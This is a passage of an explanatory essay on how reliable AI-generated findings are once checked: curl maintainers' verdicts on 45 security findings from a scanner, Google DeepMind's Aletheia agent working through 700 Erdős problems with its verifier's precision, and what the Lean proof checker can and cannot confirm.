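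The number of real vulnerabilities in curl kept rising. A release planned for 14 October would fix 22 of them, and the team brought it forward by a few weeks because one was serious (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Later in October, the project began asking people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, partly so that more people could help sort them. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, although in April Stenberg had expected closer to 50 for the whole year.

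### Forty-five findings from one scanner

The clearest figures come from curl, which in November 2026 joined a programme in which Anthropic scans important free software. The scanner's first message reported 45 security vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low. Stenberg (2026) lists the maintainers' decision on each in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings | Share |
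|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of these 45 objections, 41 (91%) were valid as claims that the code had a fault, but only five were valid as claims that the fault was a security vulnerability. A precision figure for a code reviewer therefore means little unless readers know which claim was checked.

Earlier in 2026, about 43% of reports from other sources described an ordinary bug. If roughly another 15% described a vulnerability, as in April, nearly three in five described a real fault. The scanner's reports did so much more often, but they greatly overstated what the faults meant for security. Stenberg adds that curl had become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which explains part of the low confirmation rate. He notes that human reporters also have trouble judging what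 qualifies.

The 45 findings usually came with a reproducer, a small program or set of instructions that triggers the fault. This is a witness in Marro and colleagues' sense, because the maintainers can run it instead of trusting the scanner. Stenberg says that reproducers used to be difficult for reporters to produce and now take a prompt or two. But a reproducer doesn't show whether the fault matters. Models often combine curl's many options in sequences that no real application would use, and no test can determine how much maintainers should care about those cases.

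In the finding that was completely wrong, the scanner flagged correct code and proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Without a person to select among the suggested changes, a program that applied them all would have fixed some of the 41 real faults but made curl less secure in that place. Most of the proposed changes for the real faults weren't right as they stood either, and a person had to write the correction.

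This record is unusually full, but it has gaps. Anthropic's system may have discarded many findings before it sent the 45, so its raw precision could be lower than these figures suggest. Nobody knows how many of curl's real vulnerabilities it missed. The maintainers had not yet examined another 23 findings that the scanner had labelled ordinary bugs. Reviewing those would show whether it can correctly identify faults that are not security problems.

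### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Mathematicians at Google DeepMind published a record in which most of the stages are visible. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects in an online database. In December 2025, the researchers gave all 700 problems then marked "open" to Aletheia, an agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia wrote solutions and also had a verifier, a part that judged them in ordinary mathematical language. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened to them:

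| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Solutions that its verifier considered possibly correct | 212 |
| Solutions that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct solutions | 63 |
| Correct solutions to the problem that Erdős had intended | 13 |
| Solutions that seemed to be new, in whole or in part | 5 |

The verifier first filtered out 70% of the output. A group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, then quickly narrowed the remaining 212 solutions to 27 for closer study. Specialists examined these and consulted outside experts when they weren't sure a result was new.

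Of the 200 solutions that people could grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed, so the verifier's precision was 31.5%. That may still be better than random selection. If the verifier kept every correct solution, only about 9% of the solutions were correct before filtering, and filtering more than tripled that share. But nobody graded the rejected solutions, and if enough of them were correct, the verifier did no better than random selection.

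The figures put a rough limit on how good the verifier can have been. If Aletheia produced one solution per problem and all 488 that the verifier rejected were wrong, the verifier accepted 137 of the 625 wrong solutions, or 22%. This is the most favourable case, because if some of the 488 were correct, the verifier accepted a larger share of the wrong ones. DeepSeekMath-V2 had chosen among its own competition proofs far more reliably, but competition problems have clear statements and solutions of a manageable length.

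The drop from 63 to 13 has a different cause. Fifty solutions were technically correct but answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, and many of these were trivial. Sometimes the database or Erdős had left out a condition. More often, Aletheia misinterpreted an ambiguous term because nobody had told it which conventions the database uses. A verifier that misinterpreted the term in the same way would judge the solution correct.

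Even experts were slow to notice that Erdős had misstated problem 75. The database had copied the wording accurately from one of his papers, and Aletheia had correctly solved the problem as written, which wasn't trivial. Outside experts then pointed out the mistake. Recognising it took knowledge of what Erdős was trying to find out, much as dismissing GPT-5.2's objection to the CERN paper took knowledge of particle physics.

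Of the 13 remaining solutions, five had already been published, and Aletheia found them in the literature. It worked out three more itself, but people later found solutions to those problems in the literature too. The other five seemed new, though three of them solved only part of a problem, and the experts thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself. *From Solvers to Research (2026)*, a survey of the field, warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include literature searches as well as proofs and not all 700 problems were really open.

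In the literature searches, the model did find something that people had missed. Aletheia found existing solutions to those five problems, which Bloom's database had listed as open. One of them, problem 333, briefly drew attention on social media because GPT-5.2 Pro had supposedly solved it. Feng and colleagues could correct the claim because Aletheia had already found the earlier solution.

The mathematicians spent longer checking whether a solution was new and whether it answered the intended question than they did checking the proofs. The number of seemingly new solutions fell from nine to five during these checks. Feng and colleagues published the whole count because they think evidence that AI speeds up science often includes only the successes and leaves out the time people spend on failures.

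### What a proof checker can sort

Mathematicians can use Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, for part of this work. For most purposes, no model or person then needs to judge the reasoning. Most of Aletheia's wrong solutions failed because of flawed reasoning, and Lean would have rejected a formal version of such an argument.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical manuscripts written by a model, many of them with machine-checked proofs. For those, a proof-checking program did part of the sorting that people did at Google DeepMind. Readers still have to find any errors in the manuscripts without such proofs.

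Lean can only check the statement it receives, however. A person or a model must first translate the problem into Lean, and a mistake in the translation can produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. *OEIS Open (2026)* tests models on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which a Gemini-based agent had translated. The paper argues that mistranslation is relatively unlikely here, because the statements need only whole numbers and simple operations. Much of modern mathematics uses objects whose definitions depend on long chains of other definitions, which leaves more room for error.

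A faithful translation wouldn't have fixed the solution to problem 75, since the fault was in Erdős's own wording. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is new. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems, and Harmonic's system Aristotle formalized them in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research (2026)* reports that one of the problems, number 397, had been set in 2012 as an exercise for students competing for a place on China's Olympiad team.

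Formal proof also limits what a model can use. Feng and colleagues point out that only a tiny part of the mathematical literature exists in Lean, so a model that must write formal proofs can't simply cite most published theorems. Their approach let Aletheia draw on all of that literature, but the mathematicians then had to find the 137 flawed solutions themselves. A reader of a machine-checked manuscript doesn't have to search the proof for errors and can instead check whether the formal statement matches the claim in the text and whether anyone has proved it before.
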